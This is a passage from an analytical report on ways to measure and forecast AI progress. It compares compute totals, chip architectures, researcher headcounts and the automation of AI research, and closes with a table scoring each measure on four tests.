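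Such a shift is quite possible. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, especially for agents that work with long inputs. In a shortage, companies would have to choose between serving paying customers and doing research. They would also have more reason to look for cheaper ways to run their models, so a shortage could speed up efficiency gains while slowing training.

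The unit must also suit the use. OpenAI tripled the electrical power of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Compute totals understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined chip sales with measurements of how well different chips run models. It estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for 63% of the growth in agent capacity. A prediction of how many agents companies could run, based only on raw compute, would have been more than 40% too low after one year.

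Some researchers want to track each type of chip architecture separately. Peak operations per second are a theoretical limit, and poorly tuned jobs reach as little as 10 to 20% of it. Comparisons between designs can be even more misleading. For example, forecasters often track the speed of the separate memory modules that feed data to AI processors. Groq's chips would score zero on this measure, despite moving data very quickly, because their memory is on the processor itself.

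Researchers have proposed modeling each architecture's bottlenecks, from design and manufacturing to how well software uses the chips. This could reveal a jump in useful capacity that a chart of peak speed would miss. But it would require many more assumptions, and the researchers are still developing the framework. They expect graphics chips to remain dominant until about 2028, so simpler trends may be good enough until then.

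Compute is hard to divide by use mainly because companies seldom publish the shares. Ho writes that public data on post-training compute is too sparse to work out a trend, even though this use has changed so much since 2024. Satellite images can show outsiders a new data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or answer questions.

### Researchers and automated research

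The number of researchers is another possible measure, since people with good ideas can make up for some missing compute. Headcounts are easy to find, but they don't show how many people do research, because they include staff such as salespeople. Tadepalli cites staff growth of about 140% a year at AI laboratories since ChatGPT came out, but only about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. In March 2026, Epoch AI noted that job postings for sales and similar roles at frontier companies were increasing fast.

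If Tadepalli had used 23% as the growth of research staff, his efficiency ratio would have been 4.4 instead of 1.07. The 23% figure is an extreme alternative, because the leading companies grew much faster than the sector. But they also borrow ideas from the rest of the sector, so their own staff can't be the only research input.

Headcounts also count all researchers equally. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Losing a few such people may hurt a company more than the drop in its headcount suggests.

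As AI systems take on research tasks, headcounts will leave out a growing share of the effort. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure how much the systems help. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Across 246 tasks, the programmers took about a fifth longer when AI was allowed.

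AI tools have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about late 2026. METR ran a larger trial with 57 programmers in late 2025 but warned that participants had been selective about the tasks they submitted and that their time records were unreliable. By the time anyone completes a careful trial, developers may have moved on to better tools.

AI companies publish more recent figures about themselves. Anthropic divides its model research and development into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and uses its own models to rate how far AI has automated each one. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic publishes only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

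The share of tasks AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI did 26% of the work alone and the staff moved to the remaining 74%. If every kind of task stays equally necessary, research could go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, the limit is about 2.2, but reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. Work that Claude leads under human supervision still takes some staff time, so the actual gain should be smaller. A shortage of compute for experiments could reduce it further.

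In September 2026, OpenAI reported reaching a milestone it described as an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That trend can't last long, since it would mean roughly 4,000-fold growth in a year. Use could also rise quickly even if most of the extra use added little.

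For now, outsiders can't convert Anthropic's measure into OpenAI's or compare either with a long record of past progress, so a forecaster would have to guess how much capability a rise from 1% to 26% corresponds to. If the companies agreed on a common method and let others check the ratings, these figures could become a valuable early warning, because automated research should speed up before the models it helps to build come out.

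The table compares all the measures on the four tests.

| Measure | Causal link | Measurement | Stability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute totals and construction plans | Clear in experiments | Good for hardware, poor for closed models' training runs | Return changes with new methods | Years ahead |
| Capability trends (ECI, time horizon) | None, because they measure the outcome | Good for the ECI, unreliable for horizons above 16 hours | Steady for long periods, but faster since 2024 | Only by extending the trend |
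| Algorithmic efficiency | Strong, almost by definition | Poor, with estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Varies with scale and capability level | Early for developers, late for outsiders |
| Compute by use | Clearer than for totals | Figures for only a few companies | Shares can shift within a year | Spending plans sometimes, shares rarely |
| Number of researchers | Likely, but hard to separate from compute | Good for all staff, poor for researchers | Little evidence | Hiring comes before results |
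| Automation of research | Likely, but of unknown size | Companies' own ratings and milestones | Too little history to judge | Possibly months ahead, if companies publish |
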